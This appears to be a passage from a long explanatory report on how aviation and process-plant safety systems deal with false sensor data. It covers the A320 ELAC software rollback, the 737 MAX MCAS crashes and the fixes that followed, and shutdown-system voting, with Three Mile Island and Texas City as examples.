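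Airbus does not present L104 as a lesson from flight 447. Its digest entry for L104 names no accident, and in its article on preventing loss of control it credits the design of the newer A350 and unspecified "in-service events". The pitch limit fits what happened to flight 447 in 2009, but the rest of L104 more closely matches another accident. In December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia A320 carrying 162 people fell into the Java Sea after both of its yaw-damping computers lost power, the aircraft dropped into alternate law, and the crew stalled it. Airbus may have had both crashes in mind, or a longer list of incidents that ended well.

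### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico, from Cancún to Newark, when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The weather was clear and the air smooth. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). But of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

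The autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes the airline's report to the US regulator, which describes a pitch fault in the second ELAC. JetBlue's technical staff used the flight data recording to identify that computer as the cause, then replaced it. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA, the pitch-down probably occurred as one ELAC was handing over to the other. The aircraft dated from 2005, so it must have received L104 as a retrofit.

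Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus sent airlines an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). It reported that one generation of ELAC hardware, type B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running L104. Earlier software on the same hardware was not affected, and neither was any software on the newer type E. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made this mandatory the same day, and allowed at most three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to a workshop.

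ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* gives the usual figure for the number of aircraft. That was about half of all the A320-family aircraft in the world, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. In the United States the share was smaller. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work each. That comes to $255 in labour per aircraft, without parts or cancelled flights. On many aircraft a technician could load the old software in place. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that some older ones needed different hardware.

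A 100-foot drop was enough to ground half the fleet because the worst case was structural failure, and aviation regulators want failures that could destroy an aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If each of the 6,000 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need more than 50 years to reach a billion hours. L104 had been in service for only a small part of that time. One mild event isn't enough to establish the rate of severe ones, but it was hard to reconcile with a target that low.

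### How a bit flip corrupts data

Computers store numbers as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. An eight-bit memory cell holding the number 2 contains 00000010. If a high-energy particle strikes the chip and changes the third bit from the left, the cell contains 00100010, which is 34. The chip is undamaged, and the program uses 34 just as it would have used 2. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It corrupts data inside the computer after the sensor has measured correctly, as may have happened on Qantas 72.

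Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write the main standard for airborne software, reviews the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Airliners don't use radiation-hardened chips because they are bigger, heavier and slower, and use more power. Airliners do typically use memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, but this leaves the processor's own registers and cache exposed, which hold numbers while the program is working on them.

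The main protection is therefore voting among three channels that do the same calculation. Voting works better against this problem than against the frozen probes on the Lufthansa A321, because one particle is very unlikely to corrupt the same number in two separate computers.

Software can add another layer. Daniels worked on the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, where the developers identified the critical data and kept three copies of each item, one of them with every bit reversed. The number 2 would look like this:

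- first copy: 00000010
- second copy: 00000010
- reversed copy: 11111101

If a particle changes one copy, the program can restore it from the other two. If something wiped all three cells to zeros, the two identical copies would still match, but the reversed one would not, revealing the error. Other techniques on Daniels's list include repeating calculations, filtering input data and regularly checking blocks of memory for changes.

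These defences explain how a software update can make an aircraft more vulnerable to a hardware event. The particles are the same as before, but the new code may contain a number that isn't voted on or copied. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, includes the suggestion that this could be a condition in the program. Software like L104 has to decide whether the aircraft is in alternate law before it applies a limit. If a single unprotected bit holds the answer, one particle could switch on a function that should be off.

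### What is known about the cause

Nobody has shown that this happened on JetBlue 1230. The pitch-down, the injuries and the faulty ELAC are facts, but Airbus' assessment that L104 contributed is preliminary, and both EASA and the NTSB call it a possible contributing factor. The investigation was still under way when the NTSB released its preliminary report in January 2026. Investigators sent the ELACs to Thales, their manufacturer, for examination and removed other components for testing. They later brought in Germany's accident agency, with the navigation-equipment maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as its adviser, so they may not be looking at the ELACs alone.

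The role of the Sun is less certain still. Airbus mentioned solar flares in its alert and blamed intense solar radiation in its public statement, but an outside analyst found no radiation storm on the day of the flight. That weakens the solar explanation but doesn't rule out a bit flip, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive all the time and can also change a bit. Daniels suspects that such upsets are quite common at cruising altitude and that well-designed systems usually handle them. If so, the Sun's activity on 30 October matters little, and the question is why the software didn't cope.

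Daniels also suspects that L104 may have introduced functions that the other channels did not cross-check, without enough protection in the software. Daniels has built such systems but presents this as a guess. It would explain why L104 had the problem when every earlier version on the same hardware did not, but so would other faults, such as an error in how one ELAC takes over from the other. Airbus has not published the details needed to determine the cause.

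### Why Airbus went back to the old version

After Qantas 72 and the Lufthansa incident, Airbus first gave pilots a procedure. A procedure could not have helped on JetBlue 1230, because the whole event lasted about five seconds, the autopilot corrected it, and people in the cabin were already hurt by the time a pilot had recognized the problem. New software was not a quick fix either. Writing and certifying flight-control code takes months, and a rushed repair might have introduced a fault of its own, as the 1991 filter had.

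Airbus could roll back to L103+ because it already existed, had regulatory approval and ran on the same aircraft. Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* puts the work at two to three hours per aircraft. The rollback was also easier because regulators had never required L104's pitch limit, so an A320 without it still met every certification rule.

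The rollback removed the protection, so a crew in alternate law on a rolled-back A320 can again pull the nose up without a limit, as the crew of flight 447 did. Airbus' figures suggest that the added risk is modest in the short run. The company counts about one significant upset every two years across all its aircraft, and no fatal loss-of-control accident in the past ten years. A few years without the pitch limit probably add less risk than a few years with computers that might move the elevators without a command. That comparison would change if the rollback became permanent, since stalls in alternate law are rare but have killed hundreds of people.

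Pilots also faced a smaller problem, because they have to know which protections their aircraft has. Airbus planned to correct the flight documentation within a month of each airline reporting that the work was done. In the meantime, it sent out a notice about the differences. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, gave airlines seven days from its effective date to amend the flight manuals of the aircraft concerned, if they had not already done so.

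The same directive bars L104 from those aircraft but no longer requires L103+. Airlines may install any later approved ELAC that does not have the fault. EASA does not name a successor to L104. Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2026), published in February, no longer lists L104 among the upgrades for flight envelope protection, but a leaflet from the same month still offers the pitch limit and reports that 20 percent of the A320 family has it. Airbus does not explain the figure, which could include aircraft with type E computers or older aircraft outside the recall. The recall covered only aircraft with newer engines, upturned wingtips or a system that reduces loads on the wings.

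Daniels assumes that Airbus plans to restore the functions in a form that bit flips can't disrupt, and Airbus told airlines in its first alert to expect other retrofit options. If the functions return, the rollback will have been a temporary fix, like the crew procedure after Qantas 72. As of the July directive, the A320s in the recall were flying with less automation than they had in October 2025, and the only replacement their pilots had received was a corrected manual.

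## What did Boeing and the regulators change after the 737 MAX crashes?

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after takeoff, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the FAA gave pilots a written procedure while Boeing worked on new software, much as Airbus and EASA had done after Qantas 72. The second aircraft crashed while that procedure was in force. Boeing then rewrote the software so that it does less and switches itself off sooner. It has since developed additional sensor monitoring and, because Canada required it, a switch that silences a false stall warning.

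### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, the engines tend to lift the nose, which makes the pilot's control column feel lighter. US rules require the column to be harder to pull than this when an aircraft is close to a stall or turning hard. Boeing met the rules with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

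The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The stabilizer is a small wing on the tail that pilots can tilt, or "trim", so that they don't have to hold a steady force on the column. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, so a pilot who was pulling back had to pull harder. When the angle fell, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its previous position. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted.

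In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) identifies three weaknesses in the original design:

- **One sensor.** The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.
- **Repetition.** If the pilots used the electric trim switches on their control wheels, MCAS reset. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.
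- **Authority.** Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, wherever it already was. After several commands, the elevators could no longer make up for the tilt.

At low speeds, one command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second. Two uncorrected commands of that size would leave the stabilizer 5 degrees out of place.

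The pilots always had the means to override MCAS. Their trim switches could stop or reverse it at any moment, and two cutout switches between the seats disconnected the electric trim motor. In this respect they had more direct authority over MCAS than the Lufthansa crew had over the A321's stall protection.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before certification, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" hazard, meaning that the crew might have less control or more work. "Major" ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

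Boeing's rating relied on a quick response from the crew. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US accident investigators, Boeing expected pilots to notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and to correct the trim at once. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognize a runaway stabilizer and carry out the memorized procedure for it. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" against such forces, and Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models.

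Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could activate MCAS. On a real 737, such a reading also activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers messages that the two pilots' instruments disagree. The accident crews therefore had to recognize several problems at once, rather than the single problem the test pilots faced, and most of their warnings had no obvious connection to the trim.

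In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor was a replacement that a technician had miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and it read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The flight recorder shows what followed:

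1. As the nose came up for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker started. The captain's airspeed and altitude were lower than the first officer's, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.
2. The crew retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to act. It trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds.
3. The pilots trimmed the nose back up. About five seconds after they had finished, MCAS trimmed it down again, and they corrected it again.
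4. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS does not work with the flaps out, so this would have kept it off, whether or not the crew saw the connection.
5. They retracted the flaps again. Over the next six minutes MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each command, but the last few only partly.

The aircraft fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. Euronews (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

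On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. After several nose-down commands, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no warning could identify the fault and handle it using existing procedures. One crew's success is weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly since the next crew, in the same aircraft, failed to do so.

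Boeing had intended every MAX to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors differed, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional AOA gauge.

### A procedure, and a second crash

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It called this an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software. The directive gave pilots new instructions but no new control or display.

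Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people. Shortly after liftoff, the reading from its left sensor rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed part of that movement. MCAS then trimmed the nose down again. The captain reversed all of the second movement but not what remained of the first.

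The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and, as far as the recorder shows, moved them to cutout. These were the right switches, but they disconnected the pilots' own electric trim along with MCAS and left the stabilizer tilted nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They could still turn the trim wheel by hand, but that takes more effort at higher speeds. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft began its final dive.

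In December 2008, a Qantas crew had prevented a nose drop by pressing one button within half a minute. The MAX's cutout switches could only stop the trim motor from moving the stabilizer further, so a pilot had to restore the trim before using them, while the stick shaker was going and two sets of instruments disagreed. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the right remedy and still could not recover, so clearer written instructions were unlikely to be enough. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019.

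### The changes that ended the grounding

Boeing could not simply remove MCAS, as Airbus later did with L104. Without MCAS the MAX would not comply with the requirements for control forces, and Boeing proposed no other system to replace it. It kept MCAS and reduced what it could do. The FAA allowed the aircraft back into service on 18 November 2020, after more than 60,000 hours of work by its own staff, on condition that airlines and Boeing made these changes:

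| Change | Effect | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both sensors | MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Added check that leads to withdrawal |
| Middle-value selection | One oscillating sensor has little effect on MCAS | Added automation |
| One activation per event | MCAS can't act again until the angle of attack has fallen and risen once more | Limit |
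| Cap on authority | MCAS switches off before the stabilizer has moved too far for the column to counter | Limit and withdrawal |
| Monitor between flight computers | Each computer checks the other's trim commands and blocks false ones | Added automation |
| Autopilot change | In some modes, the autopilot disconnects one second after the stick shaker starts | Withdrawal |
| "AOA DISAGREE" on every aircraft | Pilots learn that the sensors differ | Restored authority |
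| Eight new or revised procedures | Pilots get clearer instructions | Restored authority |
| Special training | Pilots learn how MCAS behaves and practise dealing with failures | Restored authority |
| Sensor checks | Repair shops check calibration independently, and airlines test both sensors before the aircraft flies again | Better data |
| Separated wiring | One short circuit is less likely to move the stabilizer | Better hardware |

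The autopilot change was unrelated to the accidents, but Boeing included it in the same software. The change resembles the Airbus upgrade that disconnects the autopilot at a stall warning.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. That is enough for MCAS because it can switch off when they disagree. Flight tests confirmed that the MAX's behaviour in a stall meets the rules with or without MCAS. When it is off, the pilot loses some of the required column feel in a part of the flight envelope that airliners rarely enter. The same fix would be much less attractive for a system that the aircraft needed constantly.

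A limit tighter than 5.5 degrees would switch MCAS off needlessly, because the sensors are on opposite sides of the fuselage and their readings differ a little in normal flight. A looser limit would let larger errors through. The false readings in the two accidents were about 20 and 59 degrees too high, far beyond the 5.5-degree limit.

The middle-value selector handles smaller differences. It outputs the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous output. Suppose the previous output was 3 degrees and the good sensor still reads 3. If the bad sensor jumps to 7 and then drops to −1, the output stays at 3. The output changes only when both sensors read above it or both read below it.

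The FAA uses the term "valid erroneous" for false data that the electronics label as valid, which this report counts as a corrupted input. If the electronics instead detect a broken sensor circuit, they stop labelling its data valid, and MCAS goes back to relying on one sensor, the one still working. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That judgement doesn't cover failures with a shared cause, such as the ice that froze two probes together on the Lufthansa A321. Even so, a second failure would produce only one MCAS command, of at most 2.5 degrees.

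Most of these software changes are evidence that engineers don't always respond to false data by giving automation more to do. The new code is longer and has more checks, but its main purpose is to make MCAS act less often, move the stabilizer less and stop sooner. Pilots also kept their new procedures and training after the software was ready, unlike the A330 crews whose procedure Airbus planned to cancel.

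The monitor between the flight computers does fit the critics' description. While reviewing MCAS, Boeing and the FAA found that a very unlikely computer fault could move the stabilizer, and that pilots would have to stop it quickly. The FAA required that safety be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew", so a pilot procedure alone was not enough. Boeing made the computers detect and stop the false command themselves. Given the two crashes, this was a reasonable use of more automation.

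The revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer covers movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement. MCAS had trimmed in bursts and paused whenever the pilots intervened, so a description based on continuous movement did not fit it well. The first steps, which pilots memorize, now include controlling pitch with the column and speed with the thrust levers. All US airline pilots had to complete ground and simulator training before they could fly the MAX again.

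The NTSB had recommended that Boeing's safety assessments consider how all the alerts from a failure affect the pilots' response. The new simulator tests came closer to this. They included a sensor reading 40 degrees too high and a sensor that broke off at takeoff, and the pilots weren't told to take particular actions. But only four airline crews took part, each in at least four of seven scenarios. Such a test can expose a serious design flaw, but not how often a tired crew, surprised by the same failure on a real flight, would respond incorrectly.

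### Five checks on each sensor

After the 2020 changes, a bad sensor could no longer trigger MCAS, but it could still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays. Pilots then had to work through a long checklist. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (June 2026) describes an "enhanced angle-of-attack system" meant to deal with these problems.

Its five software monitors check each sensor against what it should be doing at that point in the flight. Boeing gives three examples:

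- As the aircraft lifts its nose for takeoff, the sensor's vane should briefly swing to a high value.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should settle near zero.
- After a collision with a bird, a vane may swing to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

The first two monitors check for a missing normal movement, and the third checks for signs of damage. If a sensor fails a check, the software stops its data from reaching other systems or replaces the data with a default value. The message "AOA FAIL" appears on the pilots' main displays and shows whether the left or right sensor failed.

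That last part improves on comparing two sensors, because the software can use physics to tell which one is wrong without a third vane. On Lion Air 610, a reading some 20 degrees too high should have failed the second check, because the vane could not have appeared to settle near zero. The Ethiopian sensor jumped to a very high value, as in the third example, although that check also depends on what happened to the heating current.

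A default value avoids passing on an obviously false number, but the software has to choose it well. On Qantas 72, the danger came when the computers went back from a stored value to live readings. Boeing does not explain how its monitors decide that a rejected sensor is healthy again, if they ever do, so the account leaves out a step that is as important as the rejection itself.

The new message helps pilots as well as the software. Pilots no longer have to infer a bad sensor from conflicting speeds and altitudes, which was part of what made the accident flights so confusing. The change restores some of the pilots' authority, but it also adds automation, because the computer first rejects the bad data and then displays what it has rejected.

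### What the old flight records can prove

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and 737 MAX for angle-of-attack failures. Jonathan Morrow, an avionics expert at the company, says the new monitors would have detected every failure they found.

This evidence is useful because it covers failures that happened in service, with real weather and wear, and not just ones an engineer thought of. Boeing also inserted simulated failures during test flights, and its pilots report that the monitors caught those too.

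Boeing does not give the number of failures, so it is unclear how strong the evidence from the perfect score is. If the monitors really missed 5 percent of failures, they would still have about a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) of catching 30 out of 30. With 300 failures, even monitors that missed only 1 percent would get a perfect score just 5 percent of the time or so.

This calculation also assumes that the engineers had not seen the cases before they designed the monitors. If they used the same failures to choose the checks and set the thresholds, a perfect score is much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch new failures. A fairer test would use records held back until the design was finished, but Boeing doesn't say whether it held any back.

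Past records cannot contain a kind of failure that has not happened yet. The A330's filter also had a good record until Qantas 72. A search of those records can miss failures that nobody recognized, such as a sensor that was wrong by a few degrees for a short time.

The same records could also show how often the monitors would have rejected a working sensor. Without that false-alarm rate, the share of past failures the monitors would have caught means little, because a monitor that rejected everything would have caught them all. Boeing says only that the system has passed all its certification tests.

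### The switch Canada required

Boeing also added a physical switch that pilots can pull to turn off the stick shaker. Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, required it as part of its approval for the MAX's return, because the constant noise and vibration affect pilots' ability to fly safely. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the stick shaker ran from takeoff to landing.

The switch frees some of the crew's attention for diagnosing a fault and talking to each other, but it doesn't change what the flight computers do. Nate Bement, a Boeing engineering manager, describes it as a backup in case "something did get past the new monitors". Boeing is therefore using both automation and human authority against the same failure, with software as the first defence and a manual control as the second. The switch remains in the cockpit even though the software is now ready.

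If pilots can silence a stall warning, they could mistake a real one for a false one and turn it off. The crew of Air France 447 did not respond to a real stall warning. The "AOA FAIL" message should reduce this risk by giving pilots a specific reason to distrust the warning. If the monitors miss a failure, however, the message won't appear, and the crew will have to judge for themselves whether the warning is real.

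### Regulators, Congress and the deadlines

The regulators agreed that MCAS had to change but differed over what else the MAX needed. In 2020 the FAA listed seven safety issues and concentrated on making sure that safe flight did not depend on how quickly the crew reacted. The list did not include pilots' inability to silence the stick shaker. Canada, which worked with the FAA on the review, also wanted crews to have a way to silence it.

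European regulators also wanted more than the 2020 repair. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) report in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Transport Canada and EASA are now reviewing safety measures that both agencies pushed for after the crashes. The two agencies differ from the FAA mostly in emphasis, since the FAA had also required new procedures and training and has now approved the added measures.

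In a 2022 amendment to US aviation law, Congress required the additions. Newer designs must have a crew-alerting system with certain functions, while the MAX must have two enhancements or their equivalents: a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings. The MAX requirement covers aircraft already in service as well as new ones. Boeing has to pay for the work, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a December 2025 bulletin for airlines. The work involves new hardware, including a cockpit panel.

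The deadlines depend on when the 737-10, the largest MAX, is certified. According to FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), starting one year after that date, new MAX aircraft must have both enhancements to receive an airworthiness certificate. Starting three years after that date, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The deadlines therefore fall in October 2027 and October 2029. They also apply to the smallest model, the 737-7, which the FAA had certified in August with updated flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA, 2026).

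As of early December 2026, Canada and Europe have not finished their own reviews of the 737-10. Transport Canada has been running flight tests and expects to complete the work in early 2027, if the aircraft meets all Canadian requirements. Boeing expects to begin deliveries the same year. The FAA advises US airlines to fit the enhancements to their existing aircraft at the earliest suitable maintenance visit, but airlines may legally fly a MAX with only the 2020 changes until October 2029.

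## How do process plants guard against false readings, and what did their accidents change?

Unlike an aircraft in flight, refineries, fuel depots and chemical works can usually stop. Many have a second automatic system used only to shut the process down when a measurement passes a dangerous limit. Engineers keep it separate from the equipment that runs the plant, so that one false reading cannot make both fail.

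Automatic protection was missing or out of order in the 2005 accidents at Texas City and Buncefield. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, it worked, but operators turned it down because other instruments had misled them. American nuclear regulators responded to that accident mainly by giving operators better information. After the 2005 accidents, investigators emphasized automatic shutdown more.

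### A separate system that stops the process

A *safety instrumented system* consists of sensors, a final element (usually a valve) and a logic solver (a relay or computer that triggers the final element based on the sensor readings). Suppose the factory's water tank held petrol instead, making overflow the main danger. The ordinary controller would still operate the inlet valve using its float. The safety system would have its own level switch near the top of the tank, its own relay and a second valve on the inlet pipe. When the petrol reached the switch, the relay would close the second valve, regardless of what the float and the controller were doing.

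Engineers normally design a safety shutdown system so that the valve needs power to stay open. A cut cable or a blown fuse then closes the valve, which is a nuisance but safe. This design protects against missing signals, but not against a switch that has jammed in its normal position. A jammed switch sends the same signal as a working switch that hasn't been triggered, so engineers can find the fault only by testing.

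One reason to separate the safety system from the ordinary controls is that a single fault could otherwise disable both. If the float that measures a tank's level jams, the controller may overfill the tank, and a safety system that relied on the same float would fail to stop it. Separation also protects the safety system from everyday changes. At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, anyone in the control room could change the alarm settings on the ordinary gauging system, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major industrial hazards. A system with one job is also simple enough to test from end to end.

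The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronics in any industry, and a second, IEC 61511, applies the same approach to process plants. The plant's owner estimates how often an accident would happen without the safety system and decides what rate is tolerable. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without the system and the owner can accept once in 5,000 years, the system may fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed.

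The standards group such targets into four safety integrity levels. At level 1, the average probability of failure is between 0.1 and 0.01, and each higher level lowers the range tenfold. The tank's target of 0.002 falls in level 2. IEC 61511 also covers testing, changes to the system and the competence of the people who look after it, because even a well-designed system can deteriorate in use.

### What two-out-of-three voting is worth

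Let *λ* be the rate at which a sensor fails dangerously without anyone noticing, and *T* the time between tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), *λT* = 0.000001 × 8,760 = 0.00876.

Just after a test, the sensor works. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed is about *λt*. That chance rises in a straight line from zero to *λT*, so its average over the year is half the final value:

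*P*(one sensor) = *λT*/2 ≈ 0.0044

With three sensors and two-out-of-three voting, the plant shuts down when any two report a high level. The protection is lost if two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair have failed by time *t* is (*λt*)². Averaging 3(*λt*)² over the year gives

*P*(two out of three) = (*λT*)² ≈ 0.00008

That is about 57 times better than one sensor, provided that the three fail independently. To allow for common-cause failures, engineers often use a factor *β*, the share of failures that strike all the sensors at once. The formula becomes

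*P* = ((1 − *β*)*λT*)² + *βλT*/2

With *β* at 5 percent, the first term is about 0.00007 and the second about 0.00022, for a total of roughly 0.0003. The gain over one sensor falls from 57-fold to about 15-fold. Shared failures now account for more than three quarters of the remaining risk, and adding sensors of the same kind would not reduce that portion. The gain can't exceed 1/*β*, or 20-fold, however many sensors the owner installs.

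Reducing *β* helps more. The owner could measure the level in two physically different ways, or have different technicians test the sensors on different days. If that cut *β* to 2 percent, the gain would rise to about 27-fold.

Two sensors, either of which can stop the plant, would be slightly safer than three with two-out-of-three voting, with a failure probability of about 0.00024. But a single false alarm would then shut the plant down. Two-out-of-three voting prevents that, which matters for safety as well as money, because every shutdown leads to a restart, and restarts are among the most dangerous periods in a refinery.

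These numbers cover only the sensors. If the system has a single valve with the same failure rate, the valve adds another 0.0044. Going from one sensor to three then lowers the whole system's total from about 0.0088 to 0.0047, less than a factor of two.

The formulas are approximations that hold when *λT* is small, the failure rate is constant, tests find every hidden fault, and repairs are quick and leave the sensor as good as new. Testing and repair at the sites of the 2005 accidents fell far short of these conditions.

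### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

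Emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. It was high, and they had learned never to let the system fill up completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the pressurizer level did not reliably show how much water was in the reactor, which was losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the outer casings of about 90 percent of the fuel rods failed.

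This case weakens the argument for giving people the final say. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived the stuck valve. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, accepted this, but it did not accept that "operator error" was the fundamental cause, because so much in the control room and the training had misled the operators.

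The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the company had installed the misleading light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The company wired the light to the command signal instead of the valve. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not warned its customers.

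The operators had another clue, the temperature in the pipe downstream of the valve. Their procedures required them to close a backup valve if that temperature exceeded 130°F. It had been well above that for weeks, and nobody had closed the backup valve, so a high temperature no longer stood out.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards required a direct indication of the position of such valves. It also changed emergency procedures, which until then had required operators to work out which accident they were facing and choose the matching instructions. If they got the diagnosis wrong, as at Three Mile Island, they followed the wrong instructions. Eisenhut (1983), in *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements*, a letter from the NRC to plant owners, called for procedures that operators could use "without the need to diagnose specific events". Such procedures tell operators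 what to do if the plant stops performing an essential function, such as cooling the core. Airbus's procedure for blocked probes has a similar advantage.

The letter also required a display that brings together the most important measurements. It had to cover five things:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the core
- the soundness of the cooling system
- radioactivity
- conditions inside the containment building

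Eisenhut wanted operators to practise with and without the display, which was wise because the NRC did not require it to keep working after a single failure. Plant owners also had to compare the controls and instruments operators would need in an emergency with those in the control room. The NRC wanted them to promptly make any improvements that needed only paint, tape or labels.

Some of the reforms relied on automation. Plants had to make their reactors shut down at a lower pressure, and as soon as the turbine tripped, so that the relief valve would open less often. This caused more shutdowns. One proposal was to restore the old settings and install a system that would automatically close off a stuck relief valve, the fault that began the accident. NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability* records the conclusion that the automatic system was not necessary. (PORV is the abbreviation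 for this type of relief valve.)

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The liquid overflowed at the top, ran through relief valves and shot out of a vent stack. Its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs what the operators could see.

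The tower's level transmitter covered a span of only five feet near the bottom. At 11:50 a.m. it showed 8.4 feet and falling, when the liquid was 98 feet deep. The instrument worked by measuring the buoyancy of a submerged weight. Once liquid covers the weight, adding more doesn't change the reading, but heating the liquid makes it less dense, which reduces the buoyancy. The operators were heating the tower, so the reading fell while the level rose.

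Several other instruments could have exposed the error, but none did:

- A separate high-level alarm never sounded.
- The sight glass, through which workers could have seen the level, had been too dirty to use for several years.
- A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower, when probably nothing was.

Even with the false flow reading, subtracting the flow out of the tower from the flow in would have revealed the problem. The pumps were sending in 20,000 barrels a day, and according to the instruments the tower was gaining nearly 16,000 barrels a day, or more than 600 an hour. The control screen did not show the two flows in a way that made the imbalance obvious.

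Operators had reported problems with both the transmitter and the sight glass before the restart. Supervisors put off repairing the transmitter because they thought they had too little time. Crews were also used to high levels. The written procedure called for a transmitter reading of 50 percent, but they usually kept the level well above that because losing the flow from the bottom of the tower would have shut down the furnace and stopped the startup. By the day of the explosion, the operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

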